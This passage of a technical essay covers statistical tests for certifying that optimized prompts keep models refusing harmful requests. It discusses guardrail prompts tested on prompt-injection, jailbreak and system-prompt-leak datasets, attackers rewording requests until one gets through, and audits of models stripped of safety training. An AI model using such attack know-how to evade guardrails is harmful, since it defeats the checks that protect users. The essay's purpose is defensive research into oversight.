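A second experiment is closer to the problem of a degraded prompt with a good score. Dherin and colleagues started from a much longer safety instruction. With it, the model failed on 4.6% of harmful test requests but refused 44.6% of the harmless ones. They searched for unreadable text to add to the instruction. On the evaluation split, 18 versions led the model to refuse fewer harmless requests, and it did not appear to fail on more of the harmful ones.

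The first benefit held up on the test split, where all 18 versions reduced needless refusals by between 8 and 22 points. But 15 of them failed on a larger share of harmful requests than the original did, by up to 4 points. (The paper's text reports an increase for all 18, but its table shows small decreases for three.) The average failure rate across all 18 was 1.5 points higher than the original's, an increase of about a third.

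Here a check on 100 requests missed a shared drop in refusals, and the versions that passed really were better on the other measure. The paper calls this overfitting to the evaluation split. Chance acting separately on each version probably doesn't fully explain it, since 15 of 18 results moved in the same direction. All the versions were checked on the same 100 requests, which may not have included the kinds of request on which this sort of text weakens the model. The versions would then share the same error, and testing more candidates would not average it out.

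### A correction that makes the problem worse

The Bonferroni correction, the best-known standard remedy for running many tests, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 100 candidates, a 5% level becomes 0.05% for each one. If the check passes a prompt unless the test shows a drop in refusal rate, this correction lets more degraded prompts through.

Under that default, rejecting the null hypothesis means raising an alarm about a candidate, and the correction makes every alarm harder to raise. In the running example, the uncorrected gate rejects a candidate after three failures. The table shows the effect of correcting for longer searches.

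| Candidates corrected for | Level for each test | Failures needed to reject | Degraded candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3 | 81% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 4 | 94% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 5 | 98% |

Without the correction, about 16.2 of the 20 degraded candidates pass. With the correction for 100 tests, 19.7 do. The correction prevents the false rejection of only about one of the 80 acceptable candidates. This makes it a bad choice in a prompt search, where the optimizer can easily write another candidate.

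The correction is even stricter for a paired comparison with the incumbent. McNemar's exact test normally reaches significance with five losses and no gains. At the 0.05% level, it needs 11 losses and no gains, a drop of 22 points on a list of 50 requests.

The correction works as intended. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), in *Multiplicity issues in clinical trials* (2024), defines controlling the familywise error rate as controlling the probability of rejecting at least one true null hypothesis. When the null is "this candidate is as safe as the incumbent", a false pass is a failure to reject a false null, which this definition does not limit. The general trade-off is well known. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (2009) notes that Bonferroni reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and can severely reduce the power to detect an important effect.

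Drug regulators and statisticians have met the same problem with side effects. Benda (2017), in *Regulatory issues with multiplicity*, a set of slides on the European guideline, calls a multiplicity adjustment "counterproductive" when the tests are meant to flag a potential risk. *Discussion of "Multivariate Bayesian Logistic Regression for Analysis of Clinical Trial Safety Issues"* (2012) calls Bonferroni and similar adjustments inappropriate whenever the measurements concern safety. That claim is too sweeping for a prompt loop, where whether to adjust depends on which null hypothesis the test uses. But the discussion also raises a fair question about how to balance rejecting safe drugs against accepting harmful ones, which a significance level alone doesn't answer.

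A less obvious version of the mistake is to apply one multiple-testing correction to task scores and refusals together. Companies that test website changes often track success metrics, which they hope to improve, and guardrail metrics, which must not get worse. A refusal rate is a guardrail. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) found that two less strict corrections, Holm and Hommel, gained about 4.5 points of power over Bonferroni when applied to the success metrics alone. The gain disappeared when guardrails were naively added to the same set of tests. In a prompt loop, pooling the two kinds of test would also make a drop in refusals harder to flag with each task metric the operator added.

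The paper defends Bonferroni for a small set of success metrics. Its defence fits that use because rejecting the null there means claiming that a change works, and the correction makes such claims harder to establish. Under the strict default for refusals, "unsafe unless shown safe", rejecting the null means claiming that a candidate is safe enough to accept, so dividing the significance level makes acceptance harder and reduces false passes.

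## Certifying the chosen prompt after a search

The simplest remedy for lucky passes is to keep some harmful requests out of the search. The loop proposes and ranks candidates on the selection set, picks one finalist, and only then tests it on the held-out requests. Since those requests did not influence the choice, the usual error rates apply whether the search tried 10 candidates or 10,000. The 303-request test described earlier, which allows up to four failures, still passes about 5% of degraded finalists and 81% of acceptable ones.

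In the running example, when degraded candidates have a task advantage of one standard deviation, the 50-request check leaves a 40% chance that the winner is degraded. With the held-out test added, about 2% of searches end with a degraded prompt that passed and 49% with an acceptable one, so about 4% of the prompts that pass are degraded. Running the 303-request check on every candidate instead leaves about a 10% chance that the winner is degraded, and takes 30,300 runs rather than 5,303. However, with the single held-out test, no prompt passes in about half of all searches, and the incumbent stays.

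The guarantee limits how often a degraded finalist passes, not the share of passing prompts that are degraded. That share also depends on how many of the search's finalists are degraded. If 80% of finalists were degraded, about 20% of those that passed would be degraded.

### When the finalist fails

*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) bounds the risk of testing the runner-up on the same held-out requests after the first finalist fails. If a degraded finalist passes its test with probability at most p, and the operator tests up to s finalists, the chance of accepting a degraded one is at most s × p. This holds if the operator learns only whether each finalist passed and stops at the first pass. Every result before that is a fail, so the operator could have written down the whole sequence of finalists in advance.

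Five finalists tested at 5% each can therefore raise the false-pass risk to 25%. It gets close to that only if all five are degraded and fail on different requests. To stay within 5% overall, the operator can fix the number of finalists beforehand and allow fewer failures:

| Finalists allowed | Failures allowed in 303 requests | Risk of any false pass, at most | An acceptable finalist passes |
|---|---|---|---|
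| 1 | 4 | 5.0% | 81% |
| 2 | 3 | 3.7% | 64% |
| 5 | 2 | 2.7% | 42% |

The test is now harder for each finalist to pass, but the search has more chances to find one that does. If two finalists are both acceptable and their results are independent, at least one passes 87% of the time.

The bound gets much worse if the loop continues after a pass, with each accepted prompt becoming the incumbent and the next candidate being tested on the same held-out set. For k acceptances, Nakkiran and Błasiok's bound is sᵏ × p. With 100 proposals, a 3% limit and a 5% overall risk, the check needs 250 clean requests for one acceptance and 552 for three.

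The pass-or-fail condition is easy to break in practice. If an operator reads the failed responses and adds a line to the prompt to fix them, those requests become selection data. Even seeing a failure count gives the operator more information than the theorem allows. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest keeping a second held-out set for reporting how well the accepted prompt did.

### Presuming every candidate unsafe

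An operator can test the whole pool of candidates and then choose among those that pass, instead of testing finalists one at a time. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a general method for this. Its original uses included setting the threshold at which an image classifier reports an object, but it works for any list of options fixed before anyone looks at the test data.

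For a refusal check, the steps are:

1. For each candidate, take as the null hypothesis that its failure rate is above the operator's limit.
2. Run every candidate on the held-out requests. A candidate's p-value is the probability of seeing that few failures or fewer if its true rate were exactly at the limit.
3. Apply a correction that controls the familywise error rate, and certify the candidates whose null hypotheses it rejects.

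With a 5% familywise error rate, there is then at least a 95% probability that every certified candidate is within the limit. Because this guarantee covers all the certified prompts at once, the operator may pick any of them, even by comparing their scores on the same data. The guarantee holds even if degraded prompts tend to win on task score, though the winner's task score can still be inflated.

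With this null hypothesis, the Bonferroni correction makes acceptance stricter. When there are N candidates, a candidate needs a p-value of at most 5%/N to be accepted. The guarantee holds even though the candidates are tested on the same requests and their results are correlated.

Holm's method is slightly less strict than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/N, the next smallest with 5%/(N − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It never certifies fewer candidates than Bonferroni, but it often certifies the same number. With 100 candidates, a 1% limit and 757 requests, Holm certifies a candidate with one failure only if at least 89 others have none.

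Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe fixed-sequence testing, which avoids the correction. The operator orders the candidates before seeing the held-out results, tests each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first that isn't certified. A prompt loop could start with the candidates closest to the incumbent and move toward bolder rewrites. If the order is poor, an early failure can end the sequence before it reaches better candidates. Even if the first five candidates were all acceptable, they would all pass the 303-request test only about 35% of the time, assuming independent results.

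In a more flexible version, the operator divides the 5% among the candidates in advance, giving larger shares to the more promising ones. When a candidate is certified, its share passes to others under a plan also fixed in advance.

### What it costs to test more candidates

If the gate allows no failures, the number of requests needed to certify N candidates is

n ≥ ln(β/N) / ln(1 − p),

where β is the familywise rate and p is the limit on the failure rate. The list grows only with the logarithm of N. At a 1% limit, it goes from 299 requests for one candidate to 757 for 100, and every further tenfold increase in candidates adds about 229.

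Every candidate has to run on all 757 items on the list, though. Certifying 100 candidates at a 1% limit therefore takes 75,700 runs, more than ten times as many as the longest GEPA search described earlier.

Requiring that good candidates usually pass increases the necessary sample size further. This table uses a 5% familywise error rate, and the last column also requires that a candidate with a 1% failure rate pass at least 80% of the time.

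| Candidates | 1% limit, no failures allowed | 3% limit, no failures allowed | 3% limit, good candidates usually pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 99 | 303 (up to 4 failures) |
| 10 | 528 | 174 | 614 (up to 8) |
| 100 | 757 | 250 | 884 (up to 11) |

An operator who needs only one certified prompt may not need that much power. With 100 candidates and the 250-request rule, each of the 80 acceptable prompts has only an 8% chance of passing, but six or seven still pass on average. Choosing from so few reduces task performance, because the best measured score among six or seven prompts is typically about 1.3 standard deviations above their average, compared with 2.4 for the best of 80.

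Certifying 10 finalists from the search is often a reasonable compromise. It takes 6,140 runs to do this with good power, compared with 88,400 for the whole pool.

### Certifying a pool of guardrail prompts

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) combines prompt optimization with this kind of test. A guardrail is a filter that inspects text going into or out of an AI system. The guardrail in this paper is a general-purpose language model whose system prompt tells it to answer BLOCK or ALLOW. The goal is to find the prompt that lets through the most harmless text while keeping the missed-attack rate, the share of attacks allowed through, below a limit.

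This is close to a refusal check, with a missed attack counting as a failure to refuse. But the guardrail's prompt is meant to catch attacks, whereas an ordinary application's prompt serves some other task and weakens refusals as a side effect. The guardrail also gives a one-word answer, so the check doesn't need a separate refusal detector, which could make mistakes.

Their first procedure, CPS, certifies a fixed pool:

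1. Draw 20 random samples from the training data and run GEPA on each, which gives 20 candidate prompts.
2. Run every candidate on the attacks in a separate certification set and compute its Clopper–Pearson upper bound. The overall error level is 10%, so each bound uses 0.5%.
3. Keep the candidates whose bound is at or below the limit.
4. Return the one that allows the most harmless items in the certification set, or nothing if no candidate qualifies.

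This procedure is Learn-then-Test with a Bonferroni correction. In *Prompt Risk Control* (2024), Zollo and colleagues had already used Learn-then-Test to choose a prompt from a fixed set.

With probability at least 90%, every certified prompt has a true missed-attack rate within the limit. A second, weaker guarantee limits how far the returned prompt can fall short of the best certified one at allowing harmless text. If this guarantee may also fail 10% of the time, the gap can be up to about 12 percentage points on the largest dataset and 29 on the smallest.

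Jawad and colleagues used four datasets and put 60% of each into the certification set, with 20% for training and 20% for a final test:

| Dataset | What the guardrail must catch | Attacks for certification | Attacks for the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | Instructions hidden in outside text | 903 | 294 |
| Deepset | Direct prompt injections and jailbreaks | 149 | 55 |
| SPL | Leaks of a confidential system prompt | 140 | 52 |
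| SID | Disclosure of sensitive information | 889 | 306 |

For the first two datasets, they tried limits of 10%, 20% and 30% with two judge models, making 12 settings. CPS certified no prompt in four of them, including three of the four with a 10% limit. The small samples explain part of this. On Deepset, a prompt could miss at most 5 of the 149 attacks, or 3.4%, and still qualify at a 10% limit.

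### Why reusing a held-out set breaks the guarantee

If no candidate qualifies and the developer uses the certification results to write better ones, Learn-then-Test no longer applies, because the new candidates depend on the data that will be used to test them.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how much reusing a held-out set can inflate measured accuracy. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random measurements and a label decided by a coin toss. A simulated analyst kept the measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out set was over 63%, although no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% on new data.

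Each measurement the analyst kept had matched the held-out labels slightly by chance, and the classifier added up 500 of these small matches. A prompt loop could do the same by collecting instructions that each seemed to raise refusals a little on the held-out requests, and the combined prompt would look much safer than it was. A correction for the number of tests doesn't prevent this, because it assumes that the final prompt was among the candidates listed before testing began.

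Using a fresh held-out set for every test is safe but uses up requests quickly. Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout that gives out less information. Their Thresholdout algorithm compares the training score with the held-out score. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns little about the held-out set beyond that agreement. If they differ, it returns the held-out score with random noise and deducts one from a budget.

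In the experiment, this prevented the false 63%, but the settings were looser than the proof requires. The proven guarantee needs far more data than a refusal check could realistically collect. The theorem requires about 35 million held-out items for 100 questions answered to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one disagreement.

Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, agree that such worst-case bounds often do worse than splitting the data. Their Guess-and-Check method lets the analyst guess a value and its margin of error by any means, then checks the guess against the held-out set. A successful check reveals almost nothing about the held-out data, so the strictness of the next check barely has to change. In their simulations, Guess-and-Check beat fresh splits when there were about 2,000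 or more data points.

Another approach is to require a large improvement before accepting any change. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, prove that a self-modifying system can keep reusing one validation set under two conditions. Each new version must beat the old one by at least 2ε + τ, and it must belong to a family of limited complexity fixed before anyone saw the validation data. Here ε is the largest error the validation set is likely to make on any member of the family, and τ is the real improvement the operator wants from each change.

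For prompts, that family is very large. If it contains every 200-token text from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the standard bound for a finite family requires about 460,000 validation items to bring ε down to 5 points. Even with only 100 prompts and 1,000 items, ε is 6.4 points, so a change has to improve the measured rate by nearly 13 points. An incumbent that already refuses 99% of harmful requests can improve by at most 1 point. The rule may suit a task score that starts low, but it can't certify that refusals have stayed the same.

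### CRISP and the reusable certification set

Jawad and colleagues' second procedure, CRISP, writes new prompts during certification and protects the certification set with a version of Guess-and-Check. It starts from one hand-written prompt and makes up to two rewrites per round:

- It takes the certified prompt that allows the most harmless training items, and asks a language model to make it allow some that it wrongly blocks.
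- It takes the uncertified prompt that misses the fewest training attacks, and asks for a version that catches some of those it misses.

The rewriting model sees a few examples, all from the training set. Each new prompt then goes through these steps:

1. **Guess.** Compute an upper bound on the missed-attack rate from the training attacks. If it is above the limit, the prompt remains uncertified and the certification set stays untouched.
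2. **Check.** Otherwise, compute the same kind of bound from the certification attacks. If the training bound is higher, and so more cautious, release the training bound as the certificate.
3. **Round.** If the check fails, release a coarsely rounded version of the certification result plus a safety margin, and make all later tests stricter. If the certification set is too small to do this safely, stop the search.

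After the last round, CRISP chooses among the certified prompts using the harmless certification items, which the search has not touched.

The proof uses the same idea as the rule for replacing finalists. Once the training data and the rewriter's random choices are fixed, the replies from the certification set determine which prompt comes next. One could therefore draw a tree of every prompt that any series of replies could produce, before looking at the certification data. CRISP divides its 10% error allowance over the whole tree. A reply of only "passed" adds one branch, but a failed check returns a rounded number, which adds many branches and so uses more of the allowance.

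The table gives the results on the final test items. The first number in each cell is the share of attacks missed, and the second is the share of harmless items allowed.

| Judge model and limit | CPS, BIPIA | CRISP, BIPIA | CPS, Deepset | CRISP, Deepset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, 10% | 6% / 84% | 2% / 58% | none | 2% / 83% |
| gpt-4o-mini, 20% | 12% / 86% | 11% / 86% | 5% / 97% | 13% / 95% |
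| gpt-4o-mini, 30% | 25% / 88% | 20% / 86% | 16% / 96% | 11% / 96% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, 10% | none | 1% / 78% | none | 4% / 94% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, 20% | none | 14% / 85% | 9% / 99% | 5% / 99% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, 30% | 17% / 86% | 18% / 89% | 15% / 100% | 9% / 100% |

Every certified prompt stayed within its limit, including those for SPL and SID, where both procedures had a limit of 30% and missed between 8% and 22%. Ordinary GEPA, which maximized average accuracy, missed 40% of BIPIA attacks with gpt-5.4-mini, compared with 38% for the unoptimized prompt.

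The final tests on Deepset are too small to confirm the strictest limit, 10%. Missing 2 of 55 attacks gives a 95% upper bound of 11% on the miss rate, so the evidence for a rate below 10% has to come from the certificate. Repeated runs on BIPIA give better evidence. Jawad and colleagues redrew the splits 50 times and reran CRISP each time at limits of 20% and 30%. CRISP abstained once, and all 99 certified prompts had test miss rates within the limit, though the redraws share much of their data. The miss rates averaged 9% and 15%, about half the limits, so the procedure is stricter than the operator asked for.

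CRISP certified a prompt in all 12 settings, but its prompts were not generally better than those from CPS. In the eight settings where CPS also succeeded, the CPS prompt blocked fewer harmless items in three, the same share in four and more in one. With gpt-4o-mini and a 10% limit on BIPIA, the CRISP prompt blocked 42% of harmless items, compared with 16% for the CPS prompt.

The comparison also doesn't show that feedback from the certification set made the difference. CPS gets its candidates from GEPA, which maximized accuracy on samples of about 120 BIPIA examples or 26 Deepset examples, while CRISP directly requests prompts that miss fewer attacks. When a check succeeds, the certificate returned to CRISP is a number computed from the training set, so the search could have calculated it without certification data. The comparison lacks a useful control, which would be to run the same rewriting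 on training data alone and certify the whole pool at the end.

In a 20-round BIPIA run, CRISP produced 40 prompts and certified 21 of them. That implies up to 79,000 one-word judgements, or fewer if some prompts failed on the training set and so skipped the certification attacks. Most of the gain came in the early rounds. At a 20% limit, CRISP chose the same prompt after 40 rounds as after 10.

The certificates hold only if future attacks come from the same population as the certification set, so they do not cover an attacker who keeps rewording a request until one version gets through. Jawad and colleagues tested this kind of attack with 30 BIPIA attacks and up to 100 variants of each. The CRISP prompt with a 10% limit let through at most 7% of the attacks, while GEPA's let through 80%. This is encouraging, but the CRISP prompt also blocked 42% of harmless text, which may explain part of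 its resistance.

### Certifying refusals at lower failure rates

A refusal check usually needs a limit far below 10%. With 20 candidates and the same 10% error level, a CPS candidate could miss at most one of BIPIA's 903 attacks and still meet a 1% limit. The best CRISP prompt in the table missed 1% of the test attacks and blocked 22% of harmless items, so low limits may be hard to meet even with enough data.

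The reusable certification set becomes especially expensive. Suppose a prompt loop has a 3% limit, a 5% error level and 20 candidates, and allows no failures. The harmful requests needed are:

| Method | Harmful requests |
|---|---|
| One held-out set, fixed pool, Bonferroni | 197 |
| One held-out set, new finalists after each failure, pass or fail only, stop at the first pass | 197 |
| CRISP's version of Guess-and-Check, if no check fails | 657 (328 for training, 329 held out) |
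| A fresh held-out set for each candidate | 3,940 |

If a check fails, CRISP's rule can return a rounded result only when the held-out set has more than 2,600 harmful requests. With fewer, the search stops. For most refusal checks, it is therefore more efficient to guide the search with the selection set and use the held-out set only when the list of finalists is complete.

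## Sequential tests that stop as soon as the evidence allows

The tests so far set the number of requests in advance, so they can keep running after the result is clear. A prompt that fails on three of its first 20 harmful requests is very unlikely to have a 1% failure rate, and one with no failures after 150 is probably not at 3%. A sequential test checks the results after every response, then accepts the candidate, rejects it or runs another request. To keep its error rates down, it needs stricter limits than a test that checks the results only once.

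### Why repeated checking inflates error

Suppose an operator runs a candidate on 99 harmful requests, planning to accept it if the model refuses them all. The model fails to refuse one. The operator remembers that a 157-request test allows one failure, so they run 58 more. After a second failure, they extend the test to 208 requests, which allows two failures, and then to 257 and 303.

Each of these tests alone passes a degraded candidate with a 3% failure rate at most 5% of the time, but running them one after another passes it 11.7% of the time. The first test contributes 4.9 percentage points and the later ones 2.6, 1.8, 1.3 and 1.1. An operator who recomputes the 95% upper bound after every request and stops as soon as it drops below 3% follows the same rule and runs the same risk.

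Statisticians call this optional stopping, and the risk keeps growing as the list gets longer. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks an ordinary p-value continuously will eventually reject a true null hypothesis with probability one. Every 3% candidate would therefore eventually pass under the strict default, where the null is that the candidate is degraded, while repeated checking under the permissive default produces false rejections.

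### Wald's test for 1% against 3%

Abraham Wald published the classic solution in 1945, the sequential probability ratio test. It compares how well two specific failure rates explain the results so far. For the running example, after k failures and r refusals, the ratio of the probability under 3% to the probability under 1% is

3ᵏ × (0.97/0.99)ʳ.

Each failure triples the ratio and each refusal lowers it by about 2%. With both error rates set at 5%, Wald's limits are 19 and 1/19. The operator rejects the candidate if the ratio reaches 19, accepts it if the ratio falls to 1/19, and otherwise runs another request.

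With no failures, the ratio reaches 1/19 after 145 refusals. Each failure requires about 54 more refusals. The test rejects a candidate after three failures if they come within the first 20 requests, after four within the first 75, or after five within the first 129.

Wald's approximation for the average length of the test divides the expected log likelihood ratio at the end of the test by its expected change per request. This gives 287 requests for a candidate with a 1% failure rate and 201 for one with a 3% failure rate. Both figures are too low because the last failure usually pushes the likelihood ratio well past the stopping threshold of 19. Correcting for this raises the averages to about 300 and 230.

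The smallest fixed-size plan with both errors at or below 5% takes 521 requests and allows nine failures. It can stop at the tenth failure, which settles the result, but it averages 518 requests for a candidate with a 1% failure rate and 330 for one with a 3% rate. Wald's test therefore uses about 40% fewer requests on acceptable candidates and 30% fewer on degraded ones.

The test has no maximum length, though, and it takes longest for candidates whose failure rates fall between the two rates. A candidate with a failure rate of 1.8% needs about 440 requests on average, and some runs go well past 521. An operator with a finite list of requests also needs a rule for when the list runs out before the test reaches a decision, and the strict default is to keep the incumbent.

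### Betting against the claim that a prompt is unsafe

Wald's test requires two failure rates chosen beforehand. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that the test's guarantee was not designed for hypotheses that shift with the data, and uses e-processes instead. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that stays valid no matter when the operator checks it or why they stop.

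A sequential test is easiest to understand as a series of bets against the null hypothesis. A bettor starts with wealth of 1 and stakes part of it on each response. The payoffs are set so that if the null is true, no strategy makes money on average. Large wealth is then evidence that the null is false.

If the null is true, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality). A bettor who stops on reaching 20 has an average final wealth of at least 20 times the probability of getting there. That average can't exceed 1, so the probability is at most 1/20. The threshold for a 5% error rate is therefore 20, however often anyone checks.

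For refusals, the null under the strict default is a failure rate at or above the limit. With a 3% limit, each response multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(0.03 − x),

where x is 1 for a failure and 0 for a refusal, and λ is the size of the bet. If the true failure rate is exactly 3%, this factor averages 1. If the rate is higher, the factor averages less than 1. The bettor may change λ in light of earlier responses, but must choose it before seeing the next one. It can't exceed 1/0.97, or a failure would leave the bettor in debt. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) uses bets of this form against an "unsafe" null, and *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) builds a similar running product for the null that a risk is above its limit.

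The size of the bet determines how much a failure reduces the wealth. At the maximum bet, each refusal multiplies the wealth by 1/0.97 and a single failure reduces it to zero. The wealth then reaches 20 after 99 straight refusals, so the test is the same as the zero-failure rule. A bet of 0.687 multiplies the wealth by 1.0206 for each refusal and divides it by three for each failure, which makes the wealth the reciprocal of Wald's ratio. Reaching 20 then takes 147 straight refusals, 48 more than at the maximum bet, but the test can recover from a failure.

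The table shows how many requests each method needs before it accepts a candidate. The first column is safe to use only if the operator chose one row in advance.

| Failures so far | Fixed-size tests | Wald's test | Betting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 145 | 147 |
| 1 | 157 | 200 | 202 |
| 2 | 208 | 254 | 257 |
| 3 | 257 | 309 | 312 |
| 4 | 303 | 364 | 367 |

The betting test has nearly the same limits as Wald's but a broader guarantee, which holds for every failure rate of 3% or more, however the operator changes the plan during the test. An operator can add requests to a test that used up its requests without a decision, which a fixed-size test doesn't allow. They can also stop early and reject for any reason, because a rejection can't be a false pass.

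Suppose the operator has 421 requests, enough to accept a candidate with five failures. They can reject at the sixth failure, since the remaining requests could no longer bring the wealth to 20. This test passes 81% of acceptable candidates, the same as the 303-request plan, and 4.0% of degraded ones. It averages 255 requests for an acceptable candidate and 194 for a degraded one. The 303-request plan averages 289 and 164 if it stops at the fifth failure. When 80 of 100 candidates are acceptable, the sequential test saves only about 8% of the runs, which matters less than its flexibility at this level of power.

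### Confidence sequences

The same idea gives an interval for the failure rate that stays valid at every look. The operator runs a separate betting test against each possible rate, and the rates not yet rejected form a confidence sequence. With a 5% error level, there is at least a 95% chance that the interval contains the true rate throughout the run. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to stop a model evaluation as soon as such an interval is narrow enough.

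The choice of confidence sequence matters a great deal when failures are rare. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) puts a margin of

√[ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / 2n]

on either side of the measured rate after n samples, where δ is the error level. Its procedure stops when the whole interval is on one side of the limit. The formula is valid for any failure rate, but the margin is the same for a rate near zero as for a rate near 50%. At δ = 5%, a prompt would need nearly 3,500 straight refusals to clear a 3% limit. The betting test needs 147.

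### PACE's paired test

ZayxShawn's gate, PACE, applies betting to the comparison between a candidate and the incumbent. It works as follows:

1. Set the wealth to 1 and draw an item from the evaluation set.
2. Run both prompts on it. If both are right or both are wrong, ignore the item and draw another.
3. If only the candidate is right, multiply the wealth by 1 + λ. If only the incumbent is right, multiply it by 1 − λ.
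4. Accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α. If the items run out first, keep the incumbent.

The published settings are α = 5% and λ = 0.5, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, a loss halves it, and the threshold is 20. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, a win is no more likely than a loss, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of acceptance to 5%. ZayxShawn tested this method on task accuracy, where it accepted far fewer useless edits than a rule that accepts every higher score.

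The method does not transfer directly to refusals. Seven straight wins bring the wealth to 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6, so PACE needs at least eight. For a refusal check, a win is a request that the model refuses under the candidate but not under the incumbent, so wins can't outnumber the incumbent's failures. At a 1% failure rate, the incumbent takes 800 requests on average to produce eight failures. Even a candidate that never fails would pass only about 1% of the time with 300 requests and 13% with 500. Raising the bet almost to 1 lowers the minimum to five wins, as in McNemar's exact test, but a single loss then wipes out nearly all the wealth.

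A larger list would not solve the main problem. PACE would still accept an equally safe candidate at most 5% of the time, because it tests for improvement. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this limit for its own validation rule. As an agent's score approaches the maximum, the possible gain becomes smaller than the rule's allowance for losses and measurement error, so the rule can't certify any further improvement.

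Reversing the bets, so that lost refusals increase the wealth, turns the test into an alarm for harm. The alarm would be valid, but it brings back the permissive default and sounds only after at least eight lost refusals.

A better paired version bets against the null hypothesis that the refusal rate has dropped by at least the non-inferiority margin m. Each request multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(m − d), where d is 1 for a lost refusal, −1 for a gained refusal and 0 for agreement. With a 2-point margin and λ = 0.6, an agreement multiplies the wealth by 1.012, a loss by 0.41 and a gain by 1.61. Agreements now count as evidence, and 252 requests in a row that agree are enough to accept.

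If both prompts fail independently on 1% of requests, this test takes about 400 requests on average. The fixed-size test needs a similar number for 80% power, but the sequential test passes almost every equally safe candidate if the list is long enough.

### Sequential tests of model safety

Existing sequential safety tests are mostly designed to raise alarms. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) tests the null hypothesis that a model's behaviour has changed by no more than a chosen tolerance. The test gives the same prompts to the original and the changed model, scores both responses, and uses a small neural network to place bets against the null hypothesis. The network learns only from earlier batches, which keeps the bets valid.

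Researchers tried the test, using a toxicity score, on three chat models whose safety training they had removed by further training. For Llama 3 8B, it detected almost 80% of changes within 2,000 prompts, even in the versions closest to the original. When nothing had changed, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. An operator could use the test to watch for large changes, but as a gate it would again be permissive by default, accepting any candidate whose drop in refusals was too small to detect.

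Zhou and colleagues' method can end in a pass or a fail, and it lets the auditor choose which cases to test next based on earlier results. One e-process measures evidence against the claim that the system performs well enough on every sizeable subgroup. Another measures evidence against the claim that the auditor's search will find a failing subgroup. In some simulations, the audit reached a decision after 15 to 25 cases.

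Those fast results came from an auditor testing where failures were already known to be common. A refusal check would be much slower when only 3% of requests fail. Focusing on a category where a candidate looks weak, such as fraud requests with a cover story, could still help.

A test also takes longer to pass a system than to fail it. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully certify a pass before the auditor has used a search budget set in advance, because an auditor who learns from earlier results might still find the problem. Even then, the reliability of a pass depends on how well the auditor searches. In their experiments, weak auditors often passed systems that had a real fault.

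### Error control over an open-ended run

Even if the error rate is guaranteed for each candidate, the chance of at least one error can grow with the number of candidates tested. If 20 degraded candidates each have an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. A Bonferroni correction would divide the 5% by the number of candidates, but a loop that runs indefinitely has no fixed number to divide by.

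Alpha-spending solves this by giving each new candidate a smaller share of a fixed total, δ. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the kth tested candidate a share of δ/[k(k + 1)], so the shares never add up to more than δ, however many candidates are tested. The method is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful, but it uses a statistical test instead of a proof.

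Before each test, their procedure freezes the candidate, the incumbent and the scoring rule, and records the share of δ that the test will use. Failed and interrupted tests use up their shares too, and restarting the program must not reset the count. If each test is valid given everything that happened before it, the probability of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is at most δ. This bound comes from adding up the risks of the individual tests, so the tests need not be independent.

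In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) proposes a schedule that falls more slowly, δ/[3.39 × k × (ln(k + 1))²], and shows that an obvious version with 2 in place of 3.39 would add up to about 1.69 times the intended total.

Applied to the betting test for a 3% limit, the schedules require these numbers of straight refusals:

| Candidate | 5% for each candidate | 5% in total, split equally over 100 | 5% in total, Wu and colleagues | 5% in total, Sengupta |
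|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 147 | 373 | 181 | 171 |
| 10th | 147 | 373 | 378 | 406 |
| 100th | 147 | 373 | 599 | 583 |

The number of requests needed grows slowly from one candidate to the next, but it eventually exceeds any finite list. On 500 requests with the bet of 0.687, the wealth can't exceed about 27,000. Under Wu and colleagues' schedule, the 37th candidate needs more than that, so from then on even a perfect record isn't enough. Feng and colleagues call this problem "alpha-death". To avoid it, they control errors only within a moving window, so a test's share becomes available again once the test leaves the window. This keeps the loop productive but gives up the guarantee for the whole run.

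All these guarantees also need valid evidence for each new candidate. Wu and colleagues show that an operator may reuse a fixed pool of items by freezing the candidate and then sampling from the pool at random with replacement. The result then applies only to that pool, and alpha-spending would not detect an optimizer that overfits to it.

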